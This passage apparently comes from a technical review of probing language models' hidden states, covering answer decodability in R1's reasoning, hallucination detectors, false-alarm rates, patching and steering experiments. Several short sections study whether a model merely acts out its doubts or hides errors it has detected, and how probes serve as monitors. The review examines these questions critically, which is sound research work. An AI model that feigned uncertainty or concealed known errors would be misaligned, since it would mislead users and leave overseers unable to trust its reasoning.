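
The monitor is also limited by its instructions, which tell it not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" unless the text clearly leans towards one option. This makes it a reasonable test of whether the model has stated an answer, but not a text-only baseline, which could often predict R1's answer to an easy exam question by solving the question itself.

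### Why probes on single tokens failed

On the same task, a linear probe on one token's hidden state was only 31.9 per cent accurate, averaged over all positions in R1's MMLU responses, compared with 88.0 per cent for the attention probe. An attention probe trained on random labels scored 28.2 per cent, which is about chance. Chance is above 25 per cent here because the four answer letters aren't equally common.

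Suppose R1 is writing "Option C refers to a treaty" and has just produced "a". The hidden state at that token has to help predict "treaty", but it needn't contain the letter R1 will choose. A linear probe reads only that state, while an attention probe can give most of the weight to the end of the question or to a sentence that compares the options. Boppana and colleagues conclude that R1 doesn't keep its answer available at every token. However, they trained the linear probe with settings chosen for the attention probe, and tuning them for the linear probe might have narrowed the gap between the two.

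The amount of earlier text a probe covers may also explain why one attempt to reproduce the result failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and a probe that pooled only the latest 64 tokens. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe predicted the final letter 29.4 per cent of the time, barely above the 26.7 per cent from always guessing the most common letter. At the end it reached 91.5 per cent. Boppana and colleagues' probe for the same distilled model used every token up to the current one and averaged 64 per cent. The smaller study also failed one of its controls, and its main claim doesn't rely on this experiment.

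### A first guess or a settled belief

Boppana and colleagues describe R1 as having reached its answer early on many MMLU questions. But if a model has a first guess for each of 100 questions and its reasoning overturns 15 of them, a probe that reads the first guess will predict the final answer 85 per cent of the time from the beginning, whether or not the reasoning on the other 85 questions really checked the guess.

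In one of their own examples, R1 was asked what a print statement in Python 2 syntax outputs in Python 3. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 per cent as R1 went through the options. At step 38, R1 considered the difference between the two versions and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. A well-calibrated probe should have some reversals like this, since it is wrong about one time in ten when its confidence is 90 per cent.

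*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that a probe can decode an answer before the model would give it and before that answer is stable. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, the model's answers when asked directly usually became reliably correct only near the end of the reasoning. The paper counts a model as committed only if its answer is correct at the current point and at every later one. Forced answering addresses part of this problem for R1. It uses the model's own output and was also accurate early on MMLU, so R1 would have given those answers if stopped, but this doesn't show whether R1 would have kept them if a later step had gone differently.

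R1 changed course less often, with phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", when the probe was confident throughout. Boppana and colleagues picked out the 215 of 522 MMLU responses in which the probe started at 90 per cent confidence or more and never fell below it. These contained 0.020 changes of course per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. If R1 were only acting out its doubts, the two rates might be expected to match, so the difference fits the view that expressions of doubt usually reflect real uncertainty. However, easy questions would also produce both high confidence and little doubt. The result is weaker than the paper's summary, which says such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction. The evidence on timing was also inconsistent, since R1's reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift in the probe's prediction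 on MMLU, but this didn't hold on GPQA.

The probe's early predictions can be used to save tokens, whether or not they reflect what the model believes. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident enough and took the probe's letter as the answer. They report headline savings of up to 80 per cent of tokens on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA at similar accuracy. In the detailed results for R1, stopping at 95 per cent confidence on MMLU saved 68 per cent of tokens and kept 97 per cent of the original accuracy. On GPQA, stopping at 80 per cent confidence saved half of the tokens and also kept 97 per cent, but with 157 test questions the 3 per cent loss is only a few answers. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) instead decides when to stop using a probe's estimate of whether the latest intermediate answer is correct. It also found that models often kept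 checking an answer that was already right.

### Decisions that appear only at the end

An answer seems to become readable earlier when the task requires less reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) trained probes on hidden states from before the chain of thought, using five small models and four tasks. On two of the tasks, the AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was at least 0.988 for every model. On logical deduction, where reasoning improved the models' accuracy most, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.88.

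In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B read part of a group conversation and decide whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. When the model answered immediately, without reasoning, it chose to speak in 99 per cent of the cases where silence was right. When it reasoned first, this fell to 23 per cent, but it missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken.

Probes detected little sign of the decision until the model had finished reasoning. At 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through, their AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.631 of a classifier given only the conversation. At the end of the reasoning, it was 0.976. When Mendi and Bent fine-tuned the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe on the prompt scored 0.997, so this kind of probe can detect a decision at that position if there is one.

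The flat stretch in the middle is harder to interpret. Mendi and Bent used linear probes on single tokens, the same kind that stayed near chance on R1 while an attention probe did well, so a decision could have existed at earlier positions without being readable from the tokens they chose. At the end, where the score is high, the probe may be detecting a conclusion the model has usually already written. The analysis used 196 examples with shortened conversations. On full conversations, a modest signal did appear before the reasoning began. Even so, the difference from MMLU makes sense. R1 can answer many exam questions immediately, so its first guess often matches its final answer, whereas Qwen's first response here is almost always to speak.

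### Predicting how much reasoning is left

Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, trained linear probes to estimate how far through its reasoning a model was. They divided each chain of thought into ten equal parts and used the probes to predict which part a token came from, so guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. The best probe for Qwen3-4B had an accuracy of 35.9 per cent and was off by about one part on average.

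Its accuracy fell to 21.2 per cent on chains of thought longer than 16,000 tokens, which the researchers had left out of the training data. For DeepScaleR-1.5B, a smaller model trained for mathematics, accuracy fell from 30.7 to 13.1 per cent, close to chance. A probe that mainly reads token position would fail in this way. If most training examples end by token 12,000, it will learn that token 10,000 is near the end, but token 10,000 is only a third of the way through a 30,000-token chain of thought. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues accept that their probes may partly rely on position and typical length.

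As with response length, sampling limits how accurate any probe can be. If a model has written 4,000 tokens and could write either 1,000 or 4,000 more, depending on sampling, it is either 80 or 50 per cent of the way through.

### Whether the answer is correct

A probe for the final letter takes no account of whether the letter is right. Most recent work on that question builds on Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), who in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* trained linear probes to detect wrong answers from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Earlier studies had usually probed the last token of the prompt or the response. Orgad and colleagues instead probed the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". The table shows the AUC for Mistral-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, mathematics, and sentences that test for gender bias:

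| Token probed | TriviaQA | Math | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Last token of the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.82 |

The hidden states at the end of the question contain information about whether the model can answer at all. Once the model has written "Hartford", the probe can also use the particular answer. After that, the hidden states are increasingly about what comes next. The advantage of probing at the exact answer was not always so large. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the probe scored 0.83 there and 0.81 at the last token. Orgad and colleagues located the exact answer by having a language model read the finished response, which isn't possible while the response is still being written.

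Their probes didn't transfer well to other tasks. Most scored above 0.5 on datasets they had not been trained on, though the researchers counted a reversed signal as a success. The probes rarely beat a simple alternative, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, except on tasks that required similar skills. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) has since probed 12 models at the token before the answer, the answer itself and the final token, and reports that its findings held at all three positions.

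Orgad and colleagues also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to pick one of the answers. On TriviaQA, this raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of question on which the model had no consistent preference for the right answer. So the hidden states can help identify a correct answer that the model seldom gives. However, the probe scores each answer after the model has written it, and recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one.

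Errors in a chain of thought may be detectable early too. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) probed Qwen2.5-3B after the first step of its solutions to maths problems. The probe predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.79 (95 per cent interval 0.63 to 0.84), compared with 0.59 for a classifier based on the words of that step. They interpret the gap as the model hiding errors it has detected. A simpler explanation is that the probe is detecting hard problems, which a word-based classifier trained on few examples would struggle to do.

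To rule this out, they compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.48 for wrong solutions and 0.28 for right ones, so difficulty doesn't fully explain the scores. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the averages were 0.50 for wrong solutions and 0.45 for right ones. For a reasoning model distilled from R1, right solutions scored higher, but the difference was not significant. Each comparison used between 13 and 24 problems.

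Difficulty is an even more obvious explanation when the probe reads only the prompt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) predicted whether Qwen3-4B's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would pass its tests. A probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token had an AUC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, presumably because harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions. Di Cicco then removed the part of each hidden-state coordinate that a linear function of prompt length could predict, and the probe still had an AUC of 0.842.

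The probe therefore captures more than length. But the tasks ranged from easy to hard, and a predictor given the full problem description might do much better than one given only its token count. At best, the probe estimates how likely this model is to solve the task, which could still help a developer decide when to pass a task to a stronger model.

### Invented names in long responses

Other probes detect mistakes inside a long response. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as the model wrote them. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web to check each entity in the training responses, and every token in an entity received that entity's label.

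Even these labels can cover too much, since in "born in 2002" the mistake may be only in the last digits. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined a loss for single tokens with a loss for whole entities:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i,p_i)+\omega\sum_s \mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s,\max_{i\in s}p_i\big)$$

BCE is the usual loss for a yes-or-no prediction, $p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, $y_i$ and $y_s$ are the labels for the token and the entity $s$, and $w_i$ gives more weight to tokens inside entities. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The second term requires every token in a correct entity to score low but only one token in a false entity to score high, so the probe can learn to react to the digits and ignore "born".

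On long responses from Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUC of 0.87. A version that also lightly fine-tuned the model reached 0.90. Semantic entropy, which samples several responses and measures how much their meanings vary, scored 0.71. Probes trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long responses than probes trained on long responses.

The labels limit what we can conclude from these scores. When the researchers inserted known errors into Wikipedia text, the labelling process caught 81 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the unchanged entities. The method also isn't designed to detect false relations between real things, such as a real scientist credited with someone else's discovery.

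The probes worked almost as well on text written by other models, usually losing only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC, so they can't depend much on signals that exist only in the model that made the mistake. They may instead draw on what the model reading the text has learned to detect errors, such as a name that looks wrong.

### How false alarms add up

A probe that runs on every token has many chances to be wrong. Suppose that it wrongly flags a fraction $\alpha$ of correct tokens and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in a correct response of $T$ tokens is

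$$1-(1-\alpha)^T$$

| False alarms per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

If a probe wrongly flags 1 per cent of correct tokens and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 99 per cent of correct 500-token responses. In practice, a probe's errors tend to cluster, because neighbouring hidden states are similar. If false alarms always came in blocks of ten tokens, at the same 1 per cent rate, a response would have 50 chances of a false alarm instead of 500, and the share interrupted would fall to 39 per cent, which is still far too high for most uses.

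Scoring whole entities reduces the number of chances for a false alarm, but false alarms remain a problem. Obeso and colleagues' best probe for Llama-3.3-70B caught 72 per cent of false entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, in a response with 40 entities, 4 of them false, the probe would catch about 2.9 of the false ones and flag 3.6 of the 36 correct ones, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken. If all 40 were correct and the errors were independent, the chance of no warning at all would be $0.9^{40}$, about 1.5 per cent.

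The threshold also has to suit the length of the response. A threshold that interrupts 5 per cent of correct 100-token responses would interrupt 40 per cent of correct 1,000-token responses, again assuming independence. A developer can average the scores over several neighbouring tokens or require several high scores in a row, but either rule could miss a mistake confined to the last digits of a year.

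False alarms do less harm when a system highlights doubtful entities for a reader than when it stops the response. Obeso and colleagues tested stopping on short factual questions, replacing the answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed a threshold. The remaining answers were more often correct. But reducing false answers by a meaningful amount also removed about half of the correct ones, and the researchers consider the method impractical for deployment in this form.

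## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can perfectly identify a property that has no effect on what the model writes. Suppose a model reads a film review and then writes "good" or "bad", and its hidden state has only two coordinates. The first, $h_1$, is 1 if the review names an actor and −1 if it doesn't. The second, $h_2$, is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one. The logit of "good" minus the logit of "bad" is $3h_2$. A probe can use $h_1$ to identify every review that names an actor, but changing $h_1$ from 1 to −1 doesn't change which word the model writes.

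Researchers test which coordinates of a real model's hidden state matter by changing the state and seeing what happens to the output. They can't simply look this up because many later layers and later tokens use the state.

### Removing, adding and replacing

Amnesic probing removes the direction that a probe reads. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 along that direction, the edited state is

$$h'=h-(u\cdot h)\,u$$

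In the film example, removing the direction $u=(1,0)$ turns the state $(1,1)$ into $(0,1)$, and the logit difference stays at 3. Removing one direction is often not enough, because a new probe may find the same property along another. Researchers can keep training probes and removing the directions they find until a linear probe does no better than chance. For several perpendicular directions, stored as the columns of a matrix $V$, the formula is $h'=h-VV^{\top}h$.

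Steering adds the direction instead, giving $h'=h+\alpha u$ for some strength $\alpha$. Activation patching replaces the whole state with one from another run, as Pal and colleagues did when they transplanted the state behind "New York City" into an unrelated prompt. Removal and steering can produce states the model would never compute. A patch uses a real state, but it also transfers everything else the state contains.

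If the output changes, the model uses something along the edited direction, but it may not be the property the probe was trained to find. Suppose favourable reviews name actors more often, so the probe learns to use both coordinates, with $u=(0.8,0.6)$. Removing this direction from $(1,1)$ gives $(-0.12,0.16)$, and the logit difference falls from 3 to 0.48. The whole drop comes from the change in $h_2$, even though the result makes the model seem to rely on actors' names. An edit can also damage the model in general, so researchers should check unrelated tasks and try random directions that change the state by the same amount.

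If the output doesn't change after the edit, the model may still use the property. It may have a second copy of the property in another direction or at another token, or later layers may recompute it from the text. Leave-one-out has the same problem when two sentences contain the same fact. The edit may also have been too small, or the test may have had too few examples. A null result is more convincing if the same kind of edit has a clear effect elsewhere in the same model.

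### A rhyme at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) combined probes and interventions to study how models write rhyming couplets. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night." If it prepares the rhyme before starting the second line, the hidden state at the line break might help predict "night". They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

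Researchers trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the last word of the model's own second line. In the largest model of each family, the probe at the line break clearly beat a probe at the first token after it. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between the two probes at any layer grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. On ordinary text, probes trained to predict eight tokens ahead did about as well as word frequencies alone, even though the rhyming word in the couplets was also about eight tokens away on average.

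This control shows that rhyming text differs from other text, but one could also guess "night" well from a list of common rhymes for "fright". Ma and Rui accept that attention may have copied the rhyme word into the state at the line break without the model using it there.

For the patching tests they wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied hidden states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". After one successful patch at the word itself, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear." The table gives the share of 100 samples with the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position:

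| Model | Line-break probe beats the next position | New rhyme, patching the rhyme word | New rhyme, patching the line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | yes | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | yes | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | yes | 85% | 67% |

The probes found information about the rhyme at the line break in all four models, but only Gemma-3-27B clearly used it. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time in that model, the effect of the rhyme word fell sharply around layer 30, while the effect of the line break rose to a peak of 63 per cent at layer 33 (95 per cent interval 48 to 78). The rise alone could mean only that the model can use a rhyme patched in at the line break. The fall in the rhyme word's effect shows that the model must by then be getting the rhyme from somewhere else.

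For Qwen and Llama, the failed patches at the line break would be weak evidence alone, because the original rhyme word was still in place and could have overridden them. But patching at the rhyme word changed the rhyme even in later layers, so any information about the original word that the line break had picked up in the many earlier layers was not enough to keep these models on the old rhyme.

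Steering gave the same result. Adding the average difference between two rhyme groups at the line break produced the new rhyme 85 to 95 per cent of the time in layers 30 to 40 of Gemma-3-27B, and had no clear effect in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. In another control, Ma and Rui patched in a vector of zeros or a state from a sentence about the weather, and almost never got the new rhyme. But they ran this control only at the rhyme word.

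They also looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. Patching the five heads that attended most to the rhyme word produced the new rhyme 46 per cent of the time, or 57 per cent when the patch included only what came from that word. Testing the heads only one at a time would have missed this effect.

Five pairs of prompts is a small sample, and couplets are only one kind of text. Ma and Rui also counted any word with the right sound as a success, so Gemma may store the sound of "fear" at the line break without having chosen "appear". The result is therefore better evidence that Gemma prepares a rhyme than that it plans which word will end the line.

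### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked nine models causal questions about stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 questions, linear probes recovered the answer supported by the story at least 96.9 per cent of the time. The models' Yes/No answers were right 35 to 52.5 per cent of the time. Ding and Zhang conclude that the hidden states contain the right answer, but the models' replies follow common sense instead.

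The second half of that conclusion doesn't fit the numbers. A model that always gave the common-sense answer would get nearly all of these questions wrong and score close to 0, not 50 per cent. Many of the models were biased towards "Yes". Two of them gave that answer to all 80 questions, and Mistral-7B gave it to 95 per cent of them. The untuned Qwen2.5-7B also did almost as badly on questions that agreed with common sense, getting 53.7 per cent of those right and 48.7 per cent of the others.

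The probes may have used a simple cue. Ding and Zhang built pairs of questions by swapping the cause and the effect, and they acknowledge that the label is partly confounded with the question's format. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe was already 98.8 per cent accurate on the commonsense questions at layer 4, which is very early for causal reasoning. Villuri and colleagues' probe for logical validity did little better than chance at the same layer of a different model. Probes trained on one wording of the questions averaged only 67.2 per cent on other wordings. A text-only predictor based on the order of the two terms would show how much of the probes' accuracy such a cue could explain.

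Ding and Zhang also wrote stricter questions that separate direct causes from common causes and mere correlations. On these, the probe for Qwen2.5-14B and the model itself were both always right, so there was no gap between them to explain. When Ding and Zhang left two kinds of question out of the probe's training, its accuracy on one of those kinds fell to 8.3 per cent, while the model still answered every question correctly.

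Their interventions used layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. They removed the direction along which the hidden states of questions and their reversed versions differed most. This eliminated 96 per cent of the difference between the model's predictions for a question and for its reversed version, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. However, removing the direction of greatest difference so close to the output should make the predictions more alike, whatever that difference represents. LEACE, which erases all linearly readable information about a label, eliminated only 21.6 per cent of the difference in predictions.

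The edit was also very large. On commonsense questions, the component along this direction averaged about 26, with a standard deviation of about 4, so setting it to zero moved it nearly seven standard deviations from that average. A much smaller change, setting it to two standard deviations above the average, altered accuracy by at most 2.5 points. In a third test, replacing the whole state with one from a matched commonsense question corrected 57 per cent of 42 wrong answers. An edit that made the answers random would correct about half.

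The best evidence that the model could express the information comes from its answers rather than from a probe. When Ding and Zhang asked Qwen2.5-7B to choose between an arrow from cause to effect and its reverse, it picked the right direction 98.8 per cent of the time. With an ordinary Yes/No question about causation, the figure was 26.3 per cent.

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, report a similar gap for requests that may need outside tools. Their probes read the last prompt token and predicted whether the request needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. They compared the probes with the models' own classifications of the same requests, made after four worked examples. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right:

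| Method | 920 ordinary requests | 220 misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Probes on four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Three text-only classifiers | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |
| The models' own classifications | 54.4–69.5% | – |

The text-only classifiers also beat the models' own classifications by a wide margin, although they used nothing from inside those models. Like the probes, they were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given four. Much of the gap may therefore come from learning the researchers' labelling rules. Under one rule, "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing in the world even if the user means to book one. Fine-tuning the models on the same 1,600 labels would make the comparison fairer.

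The misleading requests are better evidence that the hidden states contain information the text-only classifiers miss. One asks how many cables a report titled "Current Stock" lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the request already gives the number. The probes did much better than the text-only classifiers on these requests, but still got about 40 per cent of them wrong. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use this information when they choose a tool, and say that testing this would require interventions.

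### Different probes, different neurons

Some researchers try to trace a property to a few neurons, which are single coordinates inside the feed-forward networks. Earlier work claimed that a small set of "hallucination neurons" predicts and influences false answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) checked this claim on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B. They fitted a logistic regression to 348,160 neurons with a penalty on absolute weights that sets most weights to zero, the same penalty ContextCite uses.

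When neurons are strongly correlated, this penalty makes the selection almost arbitrary. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the probe's weights on them must add up to 2. The weights $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,2)$ give the same predictions and the same penalty, $|w_1|+|w_2|=2$. If the neurons differ very slightly, noise in the training data can determine which one the probe selects. A penalty on squared weights would be 4 for $(2,0)$ and 2 for $(1,1)$, so it would spread the weight evenly.

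Across three sets of questions, the probes for Gemma selected 22 neurons, and 19 of them had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with a neuron that the probe left out. When Cavus and colleagues refitted the probes on resampled training data, the average overlap between two selections (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either selection) was between 0.45 and 0.69. With the squared penalty, the top-ranked neurons included at most a quarter of the original selection.

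The probes could still predict false answers, with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.974 on biomedical questions. However, Cavus and colleagues made the task easier by training only on questions that the model got right in all ten samples or wrong in all ten. The probe for a third dataset, NQ-Open, shared no neurons with the biomedical probe, yet scored 0.809 on the biomedical questions. Many different neurons evidently carry similar information, so the neurons a probe selects don't show where the model stores that information.

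The evidence that these neurons influence answers is weak. Switching off the nine selected for TriviaQA lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, but switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2. Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect beyond that of the random neurons, but their significance test compared the edited model only with the unedited one. One might also expect accuracy to rise when neurons that cause false answers are switched off, though some of the nine could predict correct answers. Cavus and colleagues did not test the model's general abilities, and they acknowledge that the edit may simply have damaged the model.

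### Patching a reasoning step into a direct answer

Patching can also test whether hidden states from a chain of thought contain what the model needs to solve a problem. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) had two models solve GSM8K problems step by step, then copied the hidden state of a single reasoning token into the end of a prompt that asked only for the answer. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6 per cent of the problems with reasoning and 8.7 per cent without it. At least one patch led to the right answer on 99.5 per cent of the problems, even though the original reasoning had often been wrong on the hardest ones.

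That figure is less impressive than it looks, because each problem had around 2,700 patches, one for each of about 170 reasoning tokens at each of 16 layers. If each patch had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed for more than 99 per cent of problems. The average success rate of a patch is more informative. For Llama, it was between 20 and 31 per cent, depending on the depth of the layer.

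It is still unclear what the patches supplied. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced the states behind successful patches with random vectors of the same length, 20.7 per cent still led to the right answer. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 42 per cent of the time and patches from the results of calculations 19 per cent, and early tokens did better than late ones. If the states supplied the answer itself, the results of calculations and late tokens should have done better. Patches from verbs and names also tended to make the model write out its reasoning, so many patches may have worked by getting the model to reason despite the instruction and solve the problem itself.

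In a follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probes predicted whether a state would lead to the right answer when patched. The average AUROC over 25 tasks was 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.80 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Because states from early tokens lead to the right answer more often, a probe could score well just by detecting a token's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher by 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen, so position can't fully explain their scores, but they might still rely on the type of token, such as whether it is a verb or a number.

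The researchers then built a direction for each question by averaging the states that had led to the right answer and subtracting half the average of those that hadn't. Rotating the last prompt state to this direction raised Llama's accuracy without a chain of thought from 46 to 85 per cent, while ordinary reasoning reached 69 per cent. However, building the direction requires knowing the correct answer. On a true-or-false question, the successful states are those that made the model choose the right word, so their average may mainly push the model towards that word.

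On GSM8K the model still wrote out short calculations, so the direction did more there than supply an answer. But averaging the directions for a task did not improve results, and neither did a first attempt to predict them from the prompt. A useful control would build directions from states that led to one particular wrong answer. If these produced that answer just as reliably, the 85 per cent would be only weak evidence that the model could have solved the questions.

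### Tracing a probe's score to words

A probe's score is a single number, so it can be the target of an attribution method. For a linear probe on a hidden state $h$, the score and its gradient with respect to the embedding $x_i$ of token $i$ are

$$s=w\cdot h+b,\qquad \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i}=J_i^{\top}w,\qquad J_i=\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i}$$

This is the same calculation as in Jacobian Scopes, except that the chosen direction is the probe's weights and the probe's layer replaces the last layer. Integrated Gradients also works.

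Attribution can then explain properties that have no logit, such as whether a response is false. It can also expose shortcuts. For the probe that predicted response lengths on Countdown, attribution should assign most of the credit to the starting number in the prompt. If it assigns most of the credit for a false-answer probe's output to the topic of the question, the probe may have learned which topics are hard.

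Comparing the map for a probe with the map for the output can suggest whether they depend on the same words. In the film example, suppose "Streep" changes the state by $(2,0)$ and "moving" changes it by $(0,2)$. Then "Streep" gets all the credit for the actor probe's result, and "moving" gets all the credit for the logit difference. But matching maps wouldn't prove that the output uses what the probe reads. A phrase such as "Streep is superb" could change both coordinates and rank first on both maps, even though the output doesn't depend on $h_1$.

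The weaknesses of attribution still apply. A gradient can miss a word whose effect has levelled off. A blank baseline may also produce a hidden state unlike any in the probe's training data, so the probe's score for that state means very little.

A probe can also put weight on activations that the property doesn't affect. Suppose $h_1$ is the property plus some noise, and $h_2$ is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the two, with weights $(1,-1)$. A word that changes only $h_2$ then gets credit without carrying any information about the property. The 25-task study compared the weights with a direction almost identical to the difference between the class averages. The median cosine similarity was only 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, where 1 would mean the same direction. The weights also varied with the training questions. The median similarity between the two least similar of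 five versions of each probe was 0.82 for Llama, compared with 0.99 for the class averages.

Two equally accurate probes can produce different attribution maps of the same text, especially if they are sparse and use different neurons. An analyst can compare maps from several probes trained on different samples, and delete the top-ranked words to see whether the probe's score changes. To find out whether the model uses the property the probe detects, the analyst still has to intervene on the hidden state.
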